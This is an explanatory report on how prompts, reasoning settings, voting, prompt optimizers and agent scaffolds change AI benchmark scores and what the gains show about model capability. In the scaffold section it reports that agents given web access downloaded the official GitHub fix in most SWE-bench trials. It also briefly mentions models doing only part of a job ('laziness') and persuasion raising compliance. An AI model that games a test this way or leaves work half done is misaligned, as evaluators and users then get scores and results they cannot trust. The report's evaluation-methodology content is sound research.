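# How much prompting and fine-tuning raise AI test scores, and what the gains show about a model's abilities

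## What does a test score measure, and what is elicitation?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, mathematics problems, programming jobs or simulated attacks on a computer network. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right. It only partly describes the model, because the same model can score much higher or lower on the same tasks depending on how the instructions are worded, which tools it can use, how much text it may write before answering, and whether someone first trained it on similar questions.

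Elicitation is the work people do after a model's main training to make it perform as well as it can on a task. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists the common methods in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers can write prompts that encourage planning, give the model a command line or internet access, collect several answers and keep the best, lead the model through a task in rounds, or have copies of it criticise one another's work.

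### Models, prompts and training

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The first and largest training run teaches the model to continue all kinds of text and produces a base model. When given a question, a base model may answer it or add three more questions, since both are plausible continuations of the text.

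The prompt is the text a model receives before it starts to write. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question, and a prompt without examples is called zero-shot. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, in this report usually on examples of one task. Unlike prompting, it changes the model's weights.

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) traces how the balance between prompting and fine-tuning has shifted. Google's BERT (2018) had to be fine-tuned separately for each task. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) could pick up many tasks from a few examples in the prompt, though its score of 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, was well below those of fine-tuned systems. Developers then fine-tuned their models to follow instructions, so that a plain request was enough.

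A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. At first, users had to ask for it. The reasoning models that came next, such as OpenAI's o1 (2024), write it at length without being asked, because their developers trained them to. Much of that training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: the model makes attempts, a program checks them, and training reinforces the correct ones. Finally, a scaffold (or harness) is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and decides when it stops. Inside a scaffold, a model can work as an agent, running a command, reading the result and choosing what to do next.

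### From question to score

GPQA-Diamond, for example, is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests, describes how the test is run in *Why benchmarking is hard*. A tester puts each question and its options into a prompt template, which may tell the model to think step by step and to finish with a line that gives a letter. The tester then sends the prompt to the model, often through an outside company that hosts it. A program searches the model's output for the letter, which is called answer extraction, and compares it with the answer key.

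Four software packages that run GPQA-Diamond each use a different prompt template, and their default temperatures (the setting for how much chance enters the choice of words) range from 0 to 1. These differences hardly matter on this test. When Epoch AI varied both settings for one open model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and a spread of that size can be due to chance on a test with only 198 questions.

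Other steps do more damage, and a model capable of answering correctly can lose the point at any of them. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found translation errors in German versions of school mathematics problems that changed the answer. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, gives the example of agent software that accidentally cuts off the task instructions. The model may also refuse on ethical grounds or reach a token limit before it finishes. Epoch AI found that some hosting companies returned empty or truncated responses, and that one never received the setting for reasoning effort, so three nominal levels of effort gave the same performance. Epoch AI counted such errors as wrong answers in that experiment, but it normally resolves them before publishing scores.

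Errors in extracting and scoring answers can greatly distort a model's test score. The code that *Mind the Gap... or Not?* examined treats every full stop in a number as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so a German "5.000", meaning five thousand, becomes 5. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of scoring errors across 36 open models and 15 tasks. They told each model to end with a "Final answer" line, scored the outputs with fixed text patterns, and compared the results with those of a more flexible grader, which agreed with human judges 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice tests, the fixed patterns scored Alibaba's Qwen-3 32B 23.8 points too low, which moved it down about 18 places in the ranking, but scored Google's Gemma-3 27B almost exactly right. Nearly all of Qwen's loss came from comparing the extracted answers with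 the answer key. On open-ended mathematics, Meta's Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points, 29 of them because the program could not find an answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues grant that following a format is also a skill, but a physics test is a poor way to measure it.

Scoring errors still affect frontier models' results. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) tested current models on new problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad. Their scorer matched answers to the key by position, so one missing line could make it reject a whole row of correct answers. On the same outputs, a better parser raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and left GPT-5.6 Sol's at 52.2, widening the gap from about 9 points to 23. The olympiad's jury, marking by hand, gave Opus 79.5 out of 100, so the better parser seems to have corrected the score rather than inflated it.

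A test score also depends on how failed steps are handled. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five inexpensive models write three programs for each of 100 tasks, then read all three and pick one. On average, this scored 8.6 points below a single attempt, mostly because the rule counted a task as failed when the picking step returned nothing usable. Under a rule that kept the first available program instead, the same outputs gave a gain of 3.6 points.

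Careful answer extraction removes most of these errors. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a two-stage procedure for multiple-choice tests. Text patterns first search the response for the answer letter, then a second language model reads the response and extracts the letter too, with the patterns as the fallback. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that a layered parser recovered the answer from 98.7% of 500 hand-checked responses. In nearly half of the remaining failures, the model had given contradictory answers, and a parser should not choose between them.

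METR calls a failure "spurious" if it is unrelated to underlying ability and a small change fixes it on almost any set of tasks. It contrasts these with "real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, and with trade-offs, such as a habit of careful checking that helps on some tasks but uses up the token budget on others. These categories are useful, but sorting failures into them takes judgement. METR describes its guidelines as informed guesses and had not tested whether the categories are valid.

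### The score, the best score and the gap

A score therefore needs its conditions attached. Write it as

S(model, setup, benchmark)

where the setup includes the prompt, the sampling settings, the tools and scaffold, the token budget, the number of attempts and the rules for extraction and scoring. Epoch AI, for instance, states for several of its tests that it runs chat models and not base models, with zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts, each model's default temperature and an empty system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Yang and colleagues use a longer formula with separate terms for information, environment, harness and budget, and add that the measured rate belongs to the stated configuration "rather than an intrinsic property of the model". Fine-tuning fits the notation a little awkwardly, because it changes the model. The simplest convention is to let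 "model" mean the starting weights and to count any further training as part of the setup.

Now let C be a class of setups that somebody has agreed to allow. The elicited capability is the best score within that class:

E(model, C, benchmark) = the maximum of S(model, s, benchmark) over all setups s in C

The elicitation gap is the distance from there to the score in the setup actually used, s₀:

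gap = E(model, C, benchmark) − S(model, s₀, benchmark)

Neither quantity is defined until C is fixed. Widening C can raise E but never lower it. In a small example from Kaliaperumal, a 1.5-billion-parameter model attempted 100 school mathematics problems. It solved 58 with one answer per problem and 62 with a vote among four answers, a difference that could easily be chance. At least one of the four answers was correct on 79 problems (researchers call the corresponding probability pass@4). The gap is 4 points if the setup must choose among the answers without help, and 21 if C includes a reliable checker. Allowing a checker is reasonable for a programming task with good automatic tests, but not for a question whose answer nobody knows yet.

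The gap also depends on the model. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran two models on 161 agent tasks at low, medium and high reasoning budgets and changed nothing else. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.3%, 34.2% and 55.9%, and GPT-5.4 scored 57.8%, 61.5% and 60.2%. If C consists of those three budgets, a tester who used only the low one would have missed 23.6 points for Gemini and 3.7 for GPT-5.4, which scored highest at medium.

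An evaluator can also restrict C to setups that stay within a set amount of money, tokens or working time, and E then becomes a curve that rises or stays flat as that amount grows. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual defaults and saw large improvements on several tests, including tests of research-level mathematics and command-line work. A cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI reports that no model it tested could finish The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a budget below 30 million tokens. But a model that reaches its limit would not always have succeeded with a higher one. In a joint testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit a limit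 of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, and doubling the limit barely changed its success rate.

Elicitation also takes human effort. METR sized its procedure for a small, experienced team working for up to a month. Nobody tries every setup in a class, so the best score found usually underestimates E. Luck can bias the score upward, because someone who tries fifty prompts and reports the best result has partly selected a lucky run. The standard remedy is to tune the setup on one set of tasks, the development set, and measure it on a separate test set. Kaliaperumal chose the configuration on 16 problems and then ran it once on the other 100.

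### Reading a gain

A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 60% to 66% and a rise from 90% to 96% are both six points. The first rise reduces failures from 40 tasks in every hundred to 34, which removes 15% of the model's errors. The second reduces them from 10 to 4, which removes 60%. In general, the share of errors removed is the gain in points divided by 100 minus the old score.

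In Yang and colleagues' programming tests, two models each wrote two programs per task and kept the one that passed more of the published examples. GPT-OSS-120B's score rose from 91% to 97%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 76% to 82%. Both gained six points, which cut errors by two thirds for GPT-OSS but only a quarter for Qwen.

A gain in percentage points measures how many more tasks the model solves. The share of errors removed matters more to someone who has to clean up after the failures, but it becomes unreliable near the top of the scale. If three answers in a hundred are wrong in the key, a perfect model scores 97%, so a rise from 90% to 96% removes six of the seven errors that could be removed, not six of ten. On a test of 100 tasks, that rise also reflects only six tasks. Neither measure makes gains on different tests comparable. Researchers have devised other measures for that,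 such as the compute-equivalent gain.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's underlying capability is what it can already do, whether or not a given test setup brings it out, and nobody observes it directly. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) follows the tradition of psychological testing and treats a capability as a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks, and where more is always better. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the older terms "competence" and "performance", and notes that failing a task does not imply that a model lacks the competence.

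The elicited score is evidence about the model's underlying capability, but it can be too low if the testers didn't find the right setup. It can also be too high if the elicitation includes training that only drills the model in the test's format, or that teaches it a new ability, as a year of lessons can teach someone enough French to pass an exam.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. Risk aversion is a propensity, and too much or too little of it can spoil the result. Ordinary test scores reflect both capabilities and propensities. For example, a model that could write a working attack on a server but declines to will fail a hacking test because of a propensity. METR counts that refusal as spurious, since a little fine-tuning would probably remove it. It does the same with "laziness",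 where a model completes part of a job and suggests that someone else do the rest. This is the right treatment for an evaluator worried about stolen weights, but a company that wants to know how the model will behave in its own product should count refusals and laziness as real results.

Elicitation matters whenever someone acts on a score. Comparisons between models are less reliable when testers try harder with some than with others. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its study of how long a task AI can complete, and less on the rest. Readers often cannot check how a model was tested. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found in *Frontier Lag* that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off, and they regard a capability claim without its setup as a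 claim about a testing configuration. Forecasts are affected too. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, so a trend drawn at a small fixed budget can understate progress by a growing amount. In safety decisions, the dangerous mistake is to underestimate a model. A developer may release a model because it scored low, and thousands of users can then look for a better setup than the evaluators found. METR (2024) therefore suggests adding a safety margin for dangerous capabilities that later enhancements could unlock.

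## How do prompts raise scores, and how much do they still add?

A prompt can change a score only because it is part of the text that the model continues. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability that depends on all the text so far, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. For a prompt P, a question x and an answer y of n tokens:

p(y | P, x) = p(y₁ | P, x) × p(y₂ | P, x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | P, x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

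A tester can make a correct answer more likely by choosing a better prompt P, such as one with few-shot examples, or by getting the model to write something useful early in its output y, as chain of thought does. Every factor depends on P, and the factors after the early part of y also depend on that text.

### Examples, written reasoning and votes

Few-shot examples show the model what kind of text should come next. After five solved multiple-choice questions, the model is much more likely to continue with a single letter than with an essay. Most testers use the same examples throughout a benchmark. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) picked new ones for each question. They turned every question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and put the five nearest training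 questions into the prompt.

Examples in a prompt can also lower scores by leading models to skip their working. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on school mathematics. When asked for only the answer, the models still wrote more than 16 tokens on 43.7% of questions, often to work the problem out. Adding five example questions with only their answers cut that share to 4.0% and lowered average accuracy by 5.7 points. When the researchers left no room for working, with or without the examples, adding the examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

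Chain of thought helps because a model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token. Writing 200 tokens of working therefore gives it much more computation than answering in a few tokens, and each intermediate result stays in the text for later steps to use. One question in Ariel and colleagues' experiment is about which number to multiply 10 by in order to divide it by 2/3, and the expected answer is 3/2. Limited to 16 tokens, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B wrote 10 × 3/2. When it wrote 218 tokens, including its reasoning, it gave 3/2. A tester can prompt for such reasoning with a phrase like "Let's think step by step" or with examples that include written-out solutions.

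Majority voting runs the model several times with some randomness and takes the most common answer. Suppose one attempt at a question is right with probability 0.6 and there is only one wrong answer to choose. The chance that at least three of five attempts are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If one attempt is right with probability 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.32. Voting therefore raises scores on questions the model usually gets right and lowers them on questions it usually gets wrong. On a multiple-choice test, the wrong votes may split among several options, so the right answer can win with less than half of the votes. Nori and colleagues also shuffled the options before each attempt, because GPT-4 was slightly more likely to choose options in some positions, regardless of their content.

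### Letting a program search for the prompt

Prompt optimizers automate the trial and error. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, used several of them through DSPy, a framework that treats the instructions and examples in a prompt as settings for a program to adjust. One optimizer, MIPROv2, works like this:

1. It runs the model on training questions and keeps the question-answer pairs that score well enough as candidate examples.
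2. A language model reads a summary of the data, the candidate examples and the results of earlier trials, and writes candidate instructions.
3. The optimizer joins one instruction to one set of examples and scores the combination on a validation set, a group of questions it keeps for this purpose.
4. A statistical model estimates from the scores so far which combinations are promising, and the optimizer tries one of those next.
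5. When the trials run out, it returns the combination with the best score.

Aali and colleagues limited the search to 13 trials, three examples per prompt and 100 validation questions, and kept the final test questions out of it. Their most expensive search cost less than $10. They also ran a simpler optimizer, BFRS, which keeps the original instruction and tries random sets of examples.

A search can still pick a bad prompt. With the prompt MIPROv2 chose, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects. It scored 64.7% with the plain prompt and 68.5% with a simple request for reasoning. The search may have gone wrong because the MMLU-Pro validation set had only 35 questions, so one lucky answer could raise a prompt's score by almost three points.

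### What a prompt cannot do

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove some limits that no amount of searching removes. A hard prompt is ordinary text. (A soft prompt, by contrast, is a set of numbers that a training procedure inserts directly into the model's input.) They consider prompts whose length is at most a polynomial function of the length of the answers, and count a task as solved when the model gives the correct answers a high enough probability. For some sets of questions, they show, every transformer with fixed weights has answer keys that no such prompt will produce. (The transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models.)

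With a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, there are about 2¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, but 20,000 yes-or-no questions have 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible answer keys. If the model always gives the same answers to the same text, each prompt produces one key, so prompts of this length can produce only a tiny fraction of the keys.

Most of those answer keys are nonsense, but the answers to a real exam follow from facts and rules that the model may have learned. So the theorem rules out prompting as a general substitute for training, though a good prompt may still exist for a particular test.

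A prompt's length also matters. Yu and colleagues prove that if a model cannot solve a long task without a prompt, then with high probability a prompt much shorter than the task will not help it do so. If the prompt is much longer than the task, then with high probability it outweighs the question so heavily that the model gives the same answer to every question of the same length that ends in the same token. Prompts whose length grows in proportion to the task avoid both problems. The second problem is an extreme case. In Aali and colleagues' experiments, MIPROv2 added about 1,800 tokens to each question and answers stayed under 200 tokens, but scores did not collapse.

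The most important result for testers is that deciding whether a prompt of a given quality exists is NP-complete, even for a single question, and finding the best one is NP-hard. For such problems, known exact methods can take impossibly long in the worst case. Practical optimizers instead try a few combinations and keep the best, so an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that no better prompt exists.

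Yu and colleagues also conclude that the sample of questions used to choose a prompt must grow roughly in proportion to the prompt's length if the prompt is to work on new questions. Aali and colleagues used far smaller samples than this bound requires. But the bound covers a free choice among all prompts of a given length, and a search that compares 13 candidates is much less likely to fit the sample by accident.

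### GPT-4 against the medical specialists

In 2023, most work on medical AI relied on special training. Google fine-tuned Med-PaLM 2 on medical questions, and the model got 86.5% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. That was the best published score at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model, got 81.4% with five fixed examples in its prompt.

Nori and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without fine-tuning by using Medprompt, a method that combines similar examples, chain of thought and voting. GPT-4 first wrote out reasoning and an answer for each training question, and the program kept only the cases where the answer was right. For each test question, the program added the five most similar cases, with their reasoning, to the prompt. GPT-4 answered five times with the options in a different order each time,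 and the program chose the most common answer. With 20 examples and 11 votes instead of five of each, the score reached 90.6%.

The standard version removed 47% of the errors that GPT-4 made when prompted with five fixed examples. Nori and colleagues credit chain of thought with 3.4 points, few-shot examples with 2.2 and voting with 2.2, though they warn that these figures depend on the order in which they added the techniques. With five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9% when the examples used its own explanations and 83.8% when they used explanations that clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2.

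The researchers set aside a fifth of each benchmark until the prompt was final. Across nine medical benchmarks, Medprompt averaged 91.3% on those unseen questions and 90.6% on the rest, so the prompt had not merely adapted to the questions its designers could see. Medprompt also beat a plain zero-shot prompt by an average of 7.3 points on eight tests that played no part in its design, in subjects including law, accounting, philosophy and nursing. This was close to its 7.1-point gain on the medical benchmarks.

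The comparison with Med-PaLM 2 does not show that prompting beats fine-tuning on equal terms, because the two systems used different underlying models and nobody in the study fine-tuned GPT-4 on the same medical data. Medprompt also needed training questions with known answers, although it looked them up at test time instead of using them to update the model's weights. The study does show that GPT-4 could already do a good deal that a plain prompt did not bring out.

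A year later, some of the same researchers tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024, *From Medprompt to o1*). It scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain zero-shot prompt, at a lower total cost than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. MedQA is public, so the model could have seen it in training. To address this, the researchers also used 275 questions from Japan's 2024 medical licensing exam, which took place after the model's training data ended. On those questions, o1-preview scored 98.2% and GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 92.7%.

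The old methods gave mixed results with o1-preview. Including five examples in the prompt significantly lowered its MedQA score, and on average across the benchmarks, examples either made no difference or lowered scores. Describing the task in more detail helped slightly. Voting still raised scores on every benchmark, but it was expensive. One pass through MedQA cost about $5 for 88% (GPT-4o with examples), $50 for 92% (GPT-4o with Medprompt) and $500 for 96% (o1-preview with five votes). Asking o1-preview to take more time made it reason at greater length, and its accuracy tended to rise.

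### Five prompting methods on one leaderboard

Medprompt was an elaborate method tried on one family of tests. Aali and colleagues at Stanford studied how ordinary prompt choices affect a leaderboard. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on seven benchmarks from HELM, a public framework for comparing language models: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, the school mathematics test GSM8K and four medical tests. They ran each model with HELM's usual prompt, DSPy's plain template, the same template with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and prompts from the two optimizers.

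HELM's usual prompt here was zero-shot and did not ask for reasoning. With it, the average score over all models and benchmarks was 60.5%. DSPy's template raised that to 61.4%, the request for reasoning to 66.2%, and the optimizers to 66.3%. So nearly all the benefit came from a short instruction to reason, and the searches added about a tenth of a point. The averages for each model, in per cent, were:

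| Model | HELM prompt | Chain of thought | Best method | Gain of best over HELM prompt, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 59.0 | 60.4 | 12.6 |

o3 Mini, the only model that ran in a reasoning mode, gained the least and scored best with the plain template, which didn't ask for reasoning. Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, gained the most. With its best prompts, it slightly outscored Llama 3.3 70B, which is about 18 times its size, on three benchmarks.

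Because the gains were uneven, the order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Some of these changes mean little because they are about as small as the margins of error. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 0.8 points behind o3 Mini to 2.2 ahead. Other changes are clear. GPT-4o trailed Gemini 2.0 Flash on GSM8K by 81.1% to 84.0% with HELM's prompt, but led by 90.7% to 84.2% when each model had its best prompt. The gap between the top two models overall, o3 Mini and Claude, shrank from about six points to three.

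The optimizers might do better on other kinds of tasks. Aali and colleagues also tested Qwen3 4B on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions about its output. Asking the model to reason raised its score from 65.4% to 75.3%, and MIPROv2 reached 78.8%. GEPA, an optimizer that has a language model reflect on earlier attempts and revise the prompt, reached 78.4%. On the main benchmarks, answers were limited to under 200 tokens, which is tight for a graduate physics problem. A higher limit might have made chain of thought look even better.

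### Experts, tips and threats

In a series of reports, the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs at the University of Pennsylvania has tested much of the popular advice about tone in prompts, such as telling the model it is an expert, offering it money, threatening it or saying please. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 4* that openings such as "You are a world-class physics expert" do not reliably improve accuracy on hard academic questions. Telling the model it was an expert in the wrong field sometimes lowered accuracy, and telling it to be a layperson or a toddler often did. Leading AI companies' guides often recommend assigning a role. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that people once assumed personas would really help, "but it matters less today".

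Zheng and colleagues (2024), whose work Ariel and colleagues summarise, also found no significant effect of personas in most cases across six models. In Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), *ReasonLab*, eight models scored 52.7% on average when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 52.5% when it asked them to reason step by step "as a reliability engineer". This is a weak test of personas because most of the questions had nothing to do with engineering, but it shows no sign of a general benefit.

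Offering a model a tip or threatening it did no better. The Wharton group tried both on GPQA and MMLU-Pro in 2025 and found no significant effect on scores, although the Google co-founder Sergey Brin had said that threats work. The evidence on politeness is thinner. *The Science of Prompting*, an AI Leadership Forum newsletter summarizing *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), reports that politeness does not always help while clear formatting and structure do.

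Social pressure affects whether a model agrees to a request. Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights* reports that persuasion techniques raised GPT-4o-mini's compliance rate from 33.3% to 72.0%. This is a change in propensity to comply, which does not help a model that is already attempting a physics question.

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) limited large open models to brief answers and saw their accuracy rise by 26 points. But that gain was on 115 of 1,485 problems, selected because large models did worse on them than small ones. A model will tend to do better under almost any new prompt on problems it got wrong partly by bad luck, so some of the 26 points probably come from the selection. Brevity also did not help on every benchmark, and on reading comprehension the large models fell slightly further behind the small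 ones.

### Have the returns to prompting fallen?

Preet and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of prompts that tell a model how to think on exam-style tests. They ran eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice benchmarks and extracted the answers the same way each time. On eight models without built-in reasoning, five prompts that asked for reasoning raised the average score from 48.3% to between 52.2% and 53.0%. These prompts ranged from a plain request to think step by step to an instruction to invent and solve similar questions first, and the differences between their scores were small enough to be due to chance.

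The same five prompts had no measurable effect on four open-weight reasoning models. The models averaged 70.8% with a plain prompt, and none of the five changed that average by more than about half a point. The models still got 29% of the questions wrong, so they had room to improve. Another technique, in which the model writes a background document and then answers from it, lowered accuracy by 3.0 points.

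Switching on a model's own reasoning sometimes raised scores much more. It raised GPT-5.4 from 61.2% to 73.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4 by only 2.1 points. Increasing the reasoning allowance eightfold then added 0.5 to 2.1 points across four commercial models, which on average used at most a fifth of the larger allowance. McFadyen and colleagues found that models can use up much larger allowances on longer tasks.

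These tests have gaps. Preet and colleagues used each technique's published template without adapting it to each model, so a careful tester might get more from it. They took one answer per question, which rules out voting among several answers. Among reasoning models, they tried the alternative prompts only on the four open-weight ones. The evidence for commercial reasoning models comes instead from the small gains of o1-preview and o3 Mini and from two studies that Ariel and colleagues list. Khan (2025) found that a constrained form of chain of thought helped GPT-4o but not GPT-5, and Rudyk and colleagues (2026) found that newer GPT models gained less from structured prompts or even lost accuracy. The Qwen models in Rudyk and colleagues' tests still benefited from examples.

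Some of the older gains may also have come partly from how the researchers extracted answers from the model's output. In Preet and colleagues' data, reading the first answer in the required format instead of the last changed one technique's score by more than 30 points, because that technique makes the model write practice answers before the real one. The other techniques' scores changed by no more than 0.2 points. Earlier papers each used their own extraction rules, which makes their claims hard to compare.

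This doesn't mean that written reasoning has become less useful. Ariel and colleagues point out that the measured gain from chain of thought depends on the baseline. In 16 of 20 published comparisons, the model was free to reason in its supposedly direct answer, so Ariel's team measured each gain against two baselines. For the requested baseline, they asked the model for its final answer without written reasoning. For the forced baseline, they wrote the start of the answer themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

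For Qwen4-Max, a current commercial flagship model that they ran with its reasoning mode off, chain of thought added 2.7 points on competition mathematics against the requested baseline and 16.0 against the forced one. The model had ignored the instruction and written a long answer to 79% of the questions. If w is the share of long answers, and long answers score about as well as chain of thought, then

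gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

which here gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 they measured. So reasoning was still worth many points to this model, but the request for it added little because the model was mostly reasoning already.

The same effect complicates claims about which models benefit. The Wharton group's second report found that chain of thought helps older and smaller models most and does almost nothing for reasoning models, but it used requested answers as its baseline. When Ariel and colleagues switched from one baseline to the other, about one in five pairs of models swapped places in the ranking by gain. On competition mathematics, each extra point of baseline accuracy went with about 1.07 more points of gain from reasoning when measured against forced answers, but 0.03 when measured against requested answers. Forcing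 an answer by starting a model's reply and cutting it short can disturb the answer in other ways, but the forced comparison still suggests that stronger models gain more from reasoning than weaker ones.

It also helps explain why small changes in wording have sometimes had large effects, since the wording can change whether a model reasons. Ariel and colleagues rewrote only the sentence that asked for the final answer. In every model whose share of long answers shifted by at least 20 percentage points, accuracy rose with that share, while accuracy on forced answers hardly changed.

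As Ariel and colleagues note, three of the leading developers no longer let users turn off reasoning in their newest flagship models. Trying more ways to say "think carefully" is unlikely to be worth the effort when testing such a model on exam questions. A clear answer format is still worth having, and taking the most common of several answers may be too if the budget allows.

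## How much does the software around the model add?

An exam question needs only one good prompt. Benchmarks that set longer jobs, such as repairing a bug in a large program, need a scaffold that calls the model many times in a loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task, a description of its tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes an action, such as a command to run or a web page to open.
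3. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the record.
4. The loop starts again, until the model submits an answer or the scaffold ends the run.

Call the record after t steps hₜ, and let c be the rule that turns this record into the text the model actually reads. The probability of the next action is then

p(aₜ₊₁ | c(hₜ))

The model's weights determine p. The scaffold determines c, what each action can do, and when the loop ends.

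Small improvements at each step can add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a 30-step task without a mistake about 55% of the time. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, that rises to 74%. Real agents can notice and undo some of their mistakes, so the true difference is probably smaller.

### The parts of a scaffold

Scaffolds differ most visibly in their tools. mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold for coding, gives the model only a command line. Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files. Extra tools can also inflate a score. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) at first gave their agents web access on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. In 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the official fix from GitHub.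 Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

Memory matters because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the record of a long job can outgrow it. When that happens, mini-SWE-agent ends the run, while Claude Code and OpenCode replace older parts of the record with a summary (compaction). In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) shrank the window to 20,480 tokens and compared two versions of a scaffold. One supplied the full conversation, while the other shortened old tool results and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. Current models usually have much larger windows, so few jobs will be this short of space.

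Some scaffolds add planning. In Triframe, one of METR's scaffolds, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the top-rated action.

Scaffolds also differ in what they do when a model's reply hits the maximum length. OpenCode does not have the model continue the reply, and Liu and Han connect this with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scoring 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The rule for stopping a run can also affect the score, even when the model has done the work. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, cancelled coding runs after 20 minutes and found that 22 of the 81 cancelled runs had already produced a correct fix. Arjmandi counted these as passes, but they would have been failures under the original plan.

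Finally, a scaffold that uses more tokens per step exhausts a fixed token budget sooner. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that one scaffold, OpenCode, used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, Goose, though some of that difference may come from how each one counts tokens. Under a tight token limit, such a difference in token use would affect scores.

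### Where scaffolds made a large difference

GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. For *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (June 2026), the independent researcher Jason Starace planned to have five models attempt each of 139 tasks three times in each of three scaffolds. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is the plain loop described above. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third makes the model write a complete plan before it can use any tools. On the harder of the two levels tested, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

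That figure leaves out runs hit by a software fault. Anthropic's service sometimes responded to a web request with an error code that the testing software could not read, and for Opus this mostly affected the two planning scaffolds. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. Counting them as wrong unfairly lowers the planning scaffolds' scores, but leaving them out may inflate those scores, since questions that lead to troublesome web pages may be harder than the rest.

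ReAct also had different tools. It had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The two planning scaffolds shared a set of tools, and their estimated performance with Opus was similar in the study's statistical model. So the gap between ReAct and the planning scaffolds could come from the tools as much as from the planning. Starace also switched off reasoning for every model, because its costs had varied unpredictably in pilot runs. A separate planning step may help more when the model cannot reason at length on its own.

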